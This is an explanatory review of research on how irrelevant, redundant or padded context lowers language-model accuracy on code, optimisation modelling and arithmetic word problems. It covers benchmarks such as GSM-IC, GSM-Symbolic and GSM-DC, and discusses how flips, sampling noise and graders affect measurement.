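# When added context lowers the accuracy of large language models on code and formal modelling tasks

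## What added context is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model, and it can include a question, instructions, data, earlier conversation or whole files of code. The model processes the prompt as tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Marini and Krus (2026), in *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models*, attribute this limit to the length of the inputs used in pretraining.

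Developers who build on these models have good reason to add context to the prompt, because a model cannot follow a rule that nobody gave it. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) list missing context as a defect, but they also list irrelevant context, excessive length and needless examples. They compiled the list from research papers and vendors' guidelines, so it shows what can go wrong but not how much each defect lowers accuracy.

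Added context here means any text in the prompt beyond the shortest statement that determines the correct answer. Errors caused by overflow are easy to explain. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the oldest text drops out, and the model breaks an instruction it no longer has. It is harder to explain why a model does worse when everything fits and the correct answer stays the same.

### Tasks that a program can check

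A structured formal task has an answer that must obey exact rules and that a program can check. Examples include writing code, logical specifications and optimisation models. For code, *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses two standard collections, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. HumanEval has 164 Python functions to complete and unit tests to run on them. LiveCodeBench has 1,055 competitive programming problems, and its checker feeds input to the program and compares what it prints with the expected output. An optimisation model names the quantities to choose (the variables), the rules they must obey (the constraints) and the thing to maximise or minimise (the objective). A separate program, the solver, then finds the best values.

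A single error matters more in an optimisation model than in an essay, because one wrong constraint makes the model describe a different problem, which the solver then solves instead. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, give the example of an "exactly two" rule that becomes "at most two". The rest of the model can still be correct. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) bases a training method on the observation that such errors may stay inside one segment of the solution.

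A program that runs can still give the wrong solution. *Text2Zinc* (2025) tested a model on writing problems in MiniZinc, a language for constraint models. With a basic prompt, 19.04% of the programs ran and only 6.34% gave the right solution. Adding parameter definitions and examples raised these shares to 36.50% and 19.04%. With added information about the shape of the data, 12.69% of the programs were right, but the share that ran was the same as with the basic prompt. *Text2Zinc* suggests that the structural information overwhelmed the model or made it over-specify, but this is a guess, as the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

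### A workshop with one sentence too many

Suppose a workshop makes x items of one product and y of another, and earns 3 euros on each of the first and 2 on each of the second. The task is to maximise 3x + 2y, with x + y at most 10, x at most 6, and neither x nor y below zero. The first product earns more per item, so the best plan is to make 6 of it and 4 of the second, which earns 18 + 8 = 26 euros.

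If the problem also states that "last year the workshop made at most 8 items", the answer is still 26, because that sentence doesn't limit this year's production. A language model that turns it into the constraint x + y ≤ 8 will write a program that runs without an error message but reports an optimum of 22 (6 of the first product and 2 of the second).

Another model might ignore the sentence, solve the problem correctly and answer "26 euros". If the grading program expects a bare number, it may mark this answer wrong too, and the two failures would look the same in a table of scores.

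If the stray number is 12 instead of 8, the error is harder to detect. The false constraint x + y ≤ 12 has no effect while the real limit is 10, so the wrong model also returns 26 and passes. If someone later raises the real limit to 15, the program reports 30 instead of 36. Experts working with Li and colleagues examined 6,292 optimisation models written by language models. For some of the language models, up to 31.1% of the answers with the correct optimal value still contained a structural error. Scores based only on the final number therefore understate this kind of damage.

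### Kinds of added context

Five kinds of added text recur in the experiments. The workshop can illustrate all of them.

| Kind | What it is | In the workshop prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | Text with no bearing on the correct answer | "Last year the workshop made at most 8 items." |
| Redundant context | True, on-topic text that repeats or follows from the rest | "So y can never be more than 10." |
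| Instructions | Directions on how to work or how to present the answer | "Write each constraint on its own line." |
| Earlier work | Code, partial models or previous attempts | A colleague's half-finished program |
| Demonstrations | Solved examples placed before the task | "Maximise 5x + y with x + y at most 4 and neither below zero. Answer: 20." |

The categories in the table can overlap. For instance, a demonstration can itself contain irrelevant text. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) put irrelevant numbers into worked examples of arithmetic problems while keeping every solution correct. It tested Llama 2, an old model family. On the harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when all the examples contained such numbers, but the 13-billion version's accuracy barely changed (55.9% and 56.1%).

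Redundant text can also help models. In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) rewrote a scheduling problem about secret shoppers, turning the workers into law enforcement officers and deleting some numerical details that followed from the rest of the problem. Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 had modelled the original correctly but failed on the shorter version. Pellegrino and Mauro suspect that the deletion caused the failures. This is plausible, but the change of story could also have contributed.

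Deleting a detail that does not follow from the rest of the prompt changes the task itself. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) deliberately removes a single explicit constraint from a programming problem while keeping the text grammatical. A better score after such a cut is evidence about the effect of the removed words, but they were not added context in the sense used here.

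### Over-aggregation

Over-aggregation has no settled meaning in research on language models. Here it means that a language model includes details from the prompt that it should have left out of its answer, or merges items it should have kept separate. The workshop model with the limit of 8 is an example of the first error. Replacing x and y with a single total would be an example of the second, because it would lose the rule that x cannot exceed 6.

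The error catalogue of Li and colleagues has the closest published names, with separate entries for a wrong aggregation level, a preference that becomes a hard constraint, and a spurious term in the objective. Two other papers use "aggregation" in different senses. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), an aggregation mistake happens when a model judges every item in a batch correctly but combines the results wrongly. In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026), the word refers to database operations such as MAX and COUNT, which agents sometimes add to queries that don't need them.

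Pellegrino and Mauro's experiments illustrate both halves of the definition. The researchers took ten classic constraint problems plus Sudoku, changed the story around each one, and then added a distracting sentence. In a problem about printing advertisement panels, the sentence mentioned that misaligned cutting sometimes makes an arrangement infeasible, but it gave no rule. Claude 4 and GPT-4 wrote constraints for misalignment anyway, while DeepSeek-R1 left it out on the grounds that the text specified no such constraint. In a car production problem retold as one about knapsacks, all three models merged the separate demands for each type into one total. That prompt had been reworded but did not yet contain a distractor, so the error illustrates merging without showing that extra text causes it.

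Claude 4 produced correct models for all eleven problems in the original wording, eight after the change of story and two after the distractor. DeepSeek-R1 went from ten to eight to five. The drop is large, but some of the distractors could reasonably be read as part of the problem. If a problem says that the company wants to maximise what each knapsack holds, a careful human modeller might well write an objective for it. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that their versions are equivalent. The distractors also affected the language models less where the problem included an explicit mathematical formulation, which leaves less room for two readings.

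### Parsing noise and prompt format

Parsing noise covers errors in reading rather than solving, and it occurs on both the input and output sides. On the input side, the model misreads the layout of the prompt. For example, it may drop an element from a long list and then reason correctly about the wrong list. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), which tested reasoning models on predicting what code would do, lists misread input as one of nine error types. Misreadings became much more common with irregular or unusually long inputs, though computation errors remained the largest group.

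On the output side, the grading program may be unable to read the model's answer. Many graders search for a fixed pattern, and how often the search fails depends heavily on the model. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching could not read 47.4% of the answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, against 1.3% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Sometimes the problem is in the model's output. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), most of the unreadable answers contradicted themselves or were buried in thousands of tokens, and some repeated one character endlessly.

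Prompt format is the layout and markup of a prompt, such as the use of plain text or JSON, the separators, and the order of the parts. Prompt-format sensitivity is a change in results when the format changes but the content does not. In an often-cited early result, Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy could shift by as much as 76 points. Added text nearly always changes the format too, and an experiment that changes both cannot show which one lowered accuracy.

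### Pass@1 and what it hides

The usual score for code is pass@1, the share of tasks that the model's first answer solves. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) defines the more general pass@k, for one task, as the event that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of that event is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A larger k can make a modest effect easy to overlook. If added context lowers p from 0.5 to 0.4, pass@1 falls by ten points, but pass@5 falls only from about 97% to 92%.

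Pass@1 can stay the same even when many task results change. If a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, and adding a paragraph to every prompt makes it fail ten of those and solve ten others, pass@1 remains 70% and the paragraph appears harmless. A flip is a task whose result changes, in either direction, when only the prompt changes, so this example has twenty flips. With b tasks lost and c gained out of N, pass@1 changes by (c − b)/N, while the flip rate is (b + c)/N.

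The word comes from work on compressed models, where the model changes and the prompt stays the same. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right while accuracy stayed nearly constant. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a clear example. On one set of 198 questions, compression changed 17.17% of the answers from right to wrong and another 17.17% from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed the same although about a third of the results changed.

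*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) measured how added text changes accuracy on individual questions. It placed about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words before questions from four benchmarks and compared each question's chance of a correct answer with and without them. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on average, but by 26.2 points in the tenth of questions with the largest losses. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the corresponding losses were 3.0 and 53.2 points. The average losses were much smaller because accuracy improved on other questions. Knowing which questions one model did worse on barely helped predict which ones another model would do worse on, and the correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was 0.00.

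These were exam and factual questions, not code, and the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Asking GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning cut the loss in the worst tenth on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The size of the effect may therefore be different for a coding agent that reasons at length, but gains and losses can still cancel out in any overall pass rate.

Some flips happen by chance, because language models usually pick each token partly at random. If a model solves a task with probability p, two runs of the same prompt will give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, about 18 in every 100 such tasks would flip with no change to the prompt. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), a study of agents that fill in forms, also found that the variation in its scores between repeated runs understated how many cases changed outcome. To correct for chance, Zhang and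 colleagues sampled each question twenty times in each condition, estimated how much apparent change chance alone would produce, and subtracted that estimate to get the 26.2 and 53.2 points above.

### What a fair test holds fixed

The correct answer to the task must be the same with and without the added text, and someone has to check that it is. The sampling settings must also be the same, especially the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and so must the amount of reasoning allowed. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but a single run then doesn't show how close the model was to the other result.

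The grader must also stay the same, and it must read answers without changing them. This is hard to ensure when the grader uses a language model to extract answers. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a task of joining the last letters of several words, in which models often put hyphens or spaces between the letters. A language model that extracts the answer may remove them and so turn a wrong output into a right one.

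Comparisons should be made task by task to show both losses and gains, and there are statistical tests for such paired results. The choice of prompts also matters, because picking the extremes after seeing the results makes any gap look bigger. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini solved 82.9% of programming problems when the prompt added only a note of extreme urgency, and 73.2% when it added a JSON format, an expert persona and moderate urgency. Switching from the first prompt to the second was 3.7 times as likely to lose a problem as to gain one. However, these prompts were the best of those with a single addition and the worst of those with three.

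Testing whether the content of added text affects accuracy also requires a control of the same length. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) gave a model several earlier, wrong solutions to a competition mathematics problem, and the model did worse than when it started afresh. Equally long fragments of solutions to other problems also lowered accuracy, by 16.4 points against the fresh start. The model scored 4.5 points higher with the wrong solutions than with these fragments, but the interval for that difference included zero. Without the control, the experiment would have seemed to show that the drop was caused by errors specific to the problem.

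A small experiment in *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (2026) shows how much these precautions matter. The experimenters gave a system the same drug-modelling problem in eight prompts, ranging from a 134-character instruction to a 1,383-character expert brief. They first counted a minimal prompt and a vague one as failures, but rescoring showed that both had produced the correct model. The long expert brief did fail, but it succeeded when they reran it unchanged. They did not rerun the successful prompts, which a fair test would have required.

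## Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic word problems

School arithmetic is a good first test of how irrelevant context affects models because each answer is a single number, and a person can usually check in seconds whether an extra sentence changes it. Most experiments start from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

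Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 of these problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each, usually just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's current age, which is 24. The researchers added that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. They generated the sentences from templates, varying the topic, the people named and the size of the numbers, and checked by hand that no sentence changed an answer. Their collection, GSM-IC, has 58,052 altered problems, and they tested models on a sample of 4,000.

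The main model tested was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family that is now only of historical interest. Given one worked example with its reasoning steps, it solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. The size of the number in the added sentence made less difference. The 95.0% is slightly inflated because the set included only problems that at least one of the prompting methods had already solved.

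An instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8%. Sampling 20 answers to each problem and taking the most common one worked better, giving 88.1%, against 96.0% for the same method on the original problems. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the altered problems. The extra sentence therefore made a correct answer less likely, but a pass@20 score would have shown hardly any effect.

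Shi and colleagues also counted the base problems that the model solved in every altered version, and found only 6 of the 100 (30 with voting). This standard is severe because each problem had about 40 versions in the test, and a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only about 13% of the time.

Some of the wrong answers clearly show over-aggregation. In one problem, Maria's bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, and the question is what she will spend on soap in a year. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. When prompted to break the problem into smaller questions, the model wrote that Maria herself buys a new bar every 10 months, calculated $80 for each such period, multiplied by 12 and answered $960. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model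 answered $96. That calculation doesn't use the 10, so a model can make an error when a distractor is present without using the distractor's number.

### Clauses that look relevant

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, criticise GSM-IC because its distractors are fairly easy to dismiss. Its templates introduce new characters and recurring off-topic subjects, such as a neighbour's shampoo, that a solver can learn to skip. They generate distractors from the problem's own story instead. In one problem, a man buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and the text also mentions that a medium pizza has 12. Another gives an hourly wage and an overtime rate that applies, then adds a deduction for shifts of under four hours, which the worker never has.

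Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* paper (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) is the best-known test of such clauses. It added "no-op" clauses, which seem relevant to the question but play no part in the solution. Accuracy fell for all the leading models tested, by up to 65%. Giving the models worked examples with similar irrelevant information helped little. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data, which mostly contains problems where every number matters, rather than reasoning formally.

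However, the more relevant a clause looks, the harder it is to be sure that it is irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun of the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its no-op problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each question, which produced 945 usable problems. Accuracy on these fell by almost the same amount as in the original paper, where GPT-4o had dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. GPT-5.5 then audited the 945 clauses and judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. Since GPT-4o was also in the original test, progress between model generations cannot explain why its drop disappeared.

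The audit has two weaknesses. With 117 questions, the test could easily miss a true loss of three or four points. The auditor was also very strict, rejecting "though last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each" as ambiguous, although many readers would ignore last season's bags. The sentence about last year's output in the workshop example is of the same type. A language model that is misled by a clause may call it ambiguous, and such a filter would remove the clauses most likely to cause errors. A second auditor kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, which reduces this concern. The rerun gives good evidence that recent models ignore plainly irrelevant clauses in school arithmetic. It doesn't show how they handle clauses that a careful person would dismiss but another model would not.

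### Distractors built from a graph

A program can avoid arguments about relevance by building the problem so that its distractors are irrelevant by construction. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built this way, called GSM-DC. The program first draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. The graph has no cycles, so the program can put the quantities in an order in which each follows from earlier ones, which gives the solution path. The program then adds distractor quantities. Arrows may run from the path to a distractor but never back, so a distractor cannot affect the answer. Finally, the program uses templates to turn each dependency into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

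In one short example, Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion market than that, and Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as Science Park has Zion markets. The task is to find the number of meat markets, which is 4 × (3 + 1) = 16. GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5, to avoid large numbers, so the recorded answer is 1. One distractor says that Engineering Campus has 4 T&T supermarkets. If a model starts from this 4 instead of the 3, it gets 5 and then 20, with a recorded answer of 0, even though its arithmetic is correct.

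GSM-DC separates such errors from others with three scores, each all-or-nothing for a given problem. Path accuracy requires the model to use every dependency it needs and no extraneous quantity, even if its arithmetic is wrong. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be correct. Final-answer accuracy depends only on the result. The model in the example above would fail on all three.

The experiment tested six models on problems with 1 to 15 distractors and solutions of two to five steps. The prompt contained five worked examples and a background section on the relevant dependencies. At five steps, the step accuracy of Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and that of GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. With 100 problems per condition, chance alone would very rarely produce drops this large. This part of the study had no condition without distractors, so it did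 not measure the effect of adding the first one.

Final-answer accuracy also declined but stayed relatively high. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict answer format, which the models had learned from the worked examples. The scoring method and the small number of possible answers may also contribute. A model that correctly calculates an unneeded quantity and then ignores it fails on path accuracy but still gives the correct answer. Because there are only five possible answers, a wrong derivation will also sometimes reach the correct one by luck. The fall in path accuracy from 43% to 19% therefore does not mean that correct answers fell by 24 points.

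The researchers report that distractors do more harm in longer solutions. They describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent δ rises from about 0.11 at two steps to about 0.49 at five. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model is equally likely to use a distractor at every step, and more distractors raise this chance from 5% to 15%. The probability of avoiding distractors at every step then falls from 90% to 72% in a two-step solution, and from 77% to 44% in a five-step solution. An early wrong quantity also causes errors in the later steps that depend on it.

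The exponents are less reliable than the direction of the trend. A step accuracy of 43% means an error rate of 57%, and multiplying this by 15^0.49 (about 3.8) gives an impossible 215%. The reported end points, error rates of 57% and 81%, imply an exponent of only about 0.13. Older results on depth are also mixed. In GSM-IC, ordinary chain-of-thought accuracy dropped markedly on problems with four or more steps, but stayed fairly steady when the model first split the problem into smaller questions.

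Training can remove much of the sensitivity to irrelevant sentences, at least in a small model. Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on 30,000 GSM-DC problems and tested it on problems of up to 15 steps, the range seen in training. On test problems with distractors, step accuracy was 35.9% after training on clean problems and 78.0% after training on problems with many distractors. The second model did as well as the first on clean test problems (82.3% and 82.0%), but training with only a few distractors lowered the clean score to 67.3%. The model trained on clean problems also made more arithmetic mistakes on correct paths, which fits the $96 answer about Maria's soap. On solutions longer than 15 steps, even the best of these models scored below 20%.

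### Noise that resembles the problem

Removing irrelevant sentences before the model sees them could prevent any harm they do. Retrieval systems do something similar, using a separate program to score each passage by how close its meaning is to the question and pass only the closest ones to the language model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *GSM-∞* (read "GSM-Infinite"). They also generated arithmetic problems from graphs, then lengthened them to about 8,000 tokens with one of three kinds of noise: random remarks such as "The sky is blue", documentary-style commentary written by GPT-4o, or extra quantities attached to the problem's own graph. The retrieval system could pass on about 2,000 tokens at a time.

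When the added text consisted of random remarks or GPT-4o's commentary, Llama 3.1 70B did better with only the sentences selected by the retrieval system than with the whole text. This advantage disappeared with the graph-based noise, which was designed to keep the retrieval system from separating necessary sentences from unnecessary ones. Most of the added quantities are directly linked to quantities in the real problem, so the sentences about them mention the same things in the same wording.

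A sentence's similarity to the question is a poor guide to its relevance in such a text. In the workshop example, a search for sentences about how many items the workshop makes would return the sentence about last year along with the real limits. To tell them apart, a reader has to start from the question and trace which quantity depends on which, which is already a large part of solving the problem. A step that extracts the relevant facts before solving would face the same difficulty.

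Zhou and colleagues ran this comparison on one language model, which is now old. Their program kept the quantities on the solution path positive and below four digits, but they acknowledge that it did not check those in the added noise, and that irregular values there sometimes caused errors. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from strange numbers rather than from resemblance.

### Whole documents as filler

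In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) instead added large amounts of text unrelated to the problem. The MIT researchers gave 13 models GSM8K problems, each followed by enough Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles to fill up to 90% of the context window. Three other conditions added much less text: a misleading or distracting instruction ("Add the name of a color before every adjective"), a few on-topic details, or both.

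| Added text | Average change in correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unrelated documents | −55.9% |
| Distracting instruction | −8.5% |
| On-topic details | −7.0% |
| Instruction and details together | −12.9% |

With the unrelated documents, GPT-4o lost 62.5% and the largest Llama model (405 billion parameters) lost 51.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, lost only 3.6%. Greater size did little to reduce the loss. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 lost 83.9%, about twice as much as its 9-billion version.

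Several problems make it hard to tell how much of these losses came from distraction. Each experiment used just 56 questions, mostly with a single run, so o1-preview's loss amounts to two questions. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, two identical runs will typically differ by about that many. Losses of 50% or more are far too large to explain this way, but many of the lost answers were failures to answer at all. In the unrelated-documents condition, models gave no answer about 30% of the time, often because they fell into endless repetition, and Llama 3.1 8B never answered. Non-answers could account for around half of the average loss. The prompt also introduced the documents as "some context you may find useful", so models received a false hint as well as padding. The amount of filler varied between models because it grew with the context window. This condition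 did not include Anthropic's models.

Each tested model wrote its own on-topic details, under instructions to leave the solution unchanged, so the models were not all tested on the same text. In the published example, the added details include a hint about which quantities to consider.

Contrary to the GSM-DC result, Chatziveroglou and colleagues found that the losses hardly varied with the number of steps in the solution. Both findings can be true because the distractors differ. A GSM-DC distractor is a quantity that a model could wrongly use in any step, so more steps mean more chances for error. A news article after the question contains few usable quantities, and a model that starts repeating itself fails on short and long problems alike. However, the test had only 56 questions, so there were also too few of the longest problems to show much of a trend.

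### Stable averages and changing answers

Unrelated text had much less effect on models from 2026. In the pseudo-word experiment described earlier as an example of hidden flips, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, along with Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Adding 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. Some models changed more: DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA. But most changes were under three points, much smaller than the losses in the MIT study. Better models don't explain all of the difference between the two studies, because the filler was also much shorter than a nearly full context window and nothing in the set-up presented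 it as useful.

Because an average can hide changes on individual questions, Zhang and colleagues estimated the change Δᵢ in the probability of a correct answer for each question i. Their instability score is the mean of |Δᵢ|, the size of the change regardless of direction. Their worst-tail degradation is the average loss in the worst tenth of questions. GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models tested without reasoning, with an instability of at most 4.9 points and a worst-tail degradation of at most 12.2 points. Random web pages and earlier question-and-answer exchanges also caused instability in GPT-5.4, so the effect doesn't depend on strange-looking text.

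Most of the errors here differ from over-aggregation. A language model classified the errors that appeared when GPT-5.4 did much worse on an MMLU-Pro question, and labelled 61.6% of them calculation errors. It labelled only 6.3% as solving a different problem from the one posed, for instance by adding a constraint. This is to be expected, because pseudo-words contain no quantities or constraints that a model could wrongly use.

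Reasoning reduced the instability, but only up to a point. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to its low setting sharply cut both instability scores and brought it close to GPT-5.5, and used roughly 130 reasoning tokens per question. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce the worst-tail loss any further in either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors had largely disappeared, and in most of the remaining failures it applied the wrong rule or solved the wrong problem. Longer reasoning seems to let a model redo its arithmetic, but it helps less once the model has misinterpreted the question.

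Ordinary sampling variation accounts for a good part of the apparent flipping, and for some models most of it. The tenth of questions with the largest losses will always include some that were merely unlucky. For the chance correction mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues calculated the same score with both "conditions" drawn from runs without added text. They also chose the worst questions using half of the runs and measured the loss on those questions in the other half, where bad luck should not repeat.

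| Model and benchmark | Loss in worst tenth, as observed | Loss expected from chance | Remainder | Loss measured on separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 65.3 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 26.6 | 18.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.9 | 12.6 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

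All figures are in percentage points. Chance explains about a fifth of the observed loss for Mistral Large 3, half of it for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, and three quarters for GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which its initial score was only 12.9%. The second method gives slightly larger losses than the subtraction in every row, so the effect remains after both checks. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the 95% interval only narrowly excludes zero, running from 1.7 to 20.9 points.

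Added text is most likely to change a model's answers to questions it already answers inconsistently, but sampling noise exaggerates this link. The correlation between the model's uncertainty on a question and the size of the change was 0.66 when both estimates came from the same runs, and 0.21 when they came from separate runs. Uncertainty did not predict whether the added text would help or hurt.

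## The effect of prompt length alone

Every filler described so far has some content, even if only pseudo-words, so a loss of accuracy could come from either the content of the added text or its length. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each problem into evidence, which holds the facts needed for the answer, and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. For the workshop problem, the profits and limits would come first, then the filler, then the request for the best plan. The filler became emptier in stages, from essays by the programmer Paul Graham to blank space to tokens hidden from the model.

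In the simplest of the four tasks, the model is given the values of 50 variables and has to add three of them. The other tasks come from GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. For HumanEval, the evidence is the function's definition and description, and the question is the instruction to write the code. For GSM8K, the evidence includes the story and some reasoning steps.

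In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to copy the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. If a model can recite the evidence but answers the question wrongly, it probably did find the evidence.

### Reciting the facts and still failing

With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as many as it did without the essays, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. The 30 problems it copied wrongly could account for at most 3 of the 24.2 points it lost. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell even further on the variable sums, from 68% to 2%, although it recited 99% of the problems.

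In other results, recitation and problem solving are harder to separate. On GSM8K, Llama lost 12.3 points in accuracy and 10.1 in recitation, so failures to find the facts could explain most of the drop. Mistral's recitation on MMLU fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of its context window. The recitation and problem-solving runs were also separate, so a model that recited a text correctly may still not have used it properly when solving the problem.

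Blank space usually lowered accuracy less than essays did, but still by a lot. In one published example, the prompt gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and then a question about the value of x3. The model restates this information and works out that x2 is 100, but then writes that it cannot determine x3 because it does not have the value of x2.

The table gives Llama's losses, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

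| Task (score without filler) | Essays | Blank space after the evidence | Blank space before the evidence | Hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums (about 96%) | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K (about 87%) | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU (about 63%) | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (57.3%) | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Putting the blank space before the evidence keeps the evidence next to the question. Accuracy fell less with this placement on variable sums and HumanEval, which suggests that separating the evidence from the question causes part of the loss on those tasks. The placement made almost no difference on GSM8K and MMLU.

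### Uneven results for larger models

Du and colleagues also tested three closed models, but only with blank space as padding. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall on variable sums, and it fell by at most 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 7.0 to 8.5 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 to 8.6 points on GSM8K, and its loss on HumanEval shrank from 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens to 1.8 at 30,000. If length alone lowered accuracy, the loss should grow with length, and it did not in these results. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and GPT-4o's 3.1-point loss on HumanEval amounts to five problems, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

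The table's variable-sum row for Claude is probably a copy of its HumanEval row. The two rows are identical, with a score of 90.2% without filler and then losses of 0.6, 5.4 and 4.8 points. These numbers fit HumanEval's 164 problems, whereas all the other variable-sum scores in the paper are whole percentages. The model's name is also inconsistent, appearing as Claude 3.5 in the table and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text.

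On MMLU, Claude's accuracy fell 67.6 points to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, which suggests that the model often refused to answer or answered in a form the grader could not read. Du and colleagues do not explain the figure, though they mention that closed models sometimes refused to recite the evidence in long prompts. Until someone inspects the answers, the drop is weak evidence that length damages reasoning.

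### What the hidden-token test rules out

When a language model processes a token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much its information contributes. Du and colleagues set the weights of all filler tokens to zero but still counted these tokens when numbering positions. The model could therefore use only the evidence and the question, as in the short prompt, but the question came some 30,000 positions later. Both open models still did worse on every task than with the short prompt, by 7.9 to 50 points.

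The filler can't have distracted the models here, because none of it reached them. However, the test doesn't show why the gap in positions lowers accuracy. The distance may interfere with attention, or the models may have seen too few distant positions in training to handle them well. Du and colleagues connect their result to earlier work on biases caused by this lack of training.

A later proof may explain why distance could matter. Many models encode positions with RoPE, which rotates the vectors that represent tokens so that the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method becomes unreliable as contexts grow. A token that gets a higher score than another at one position may get a lower score at a different position, and the probability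 of such a reversal approaches one half. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes a related weakness: moving a token by one place changes its score too little for the model to tell neighbouring positions apart. Either effect could make a model confuse the values of two variables, but neither paper establishes that this happened in the hidden-token test.

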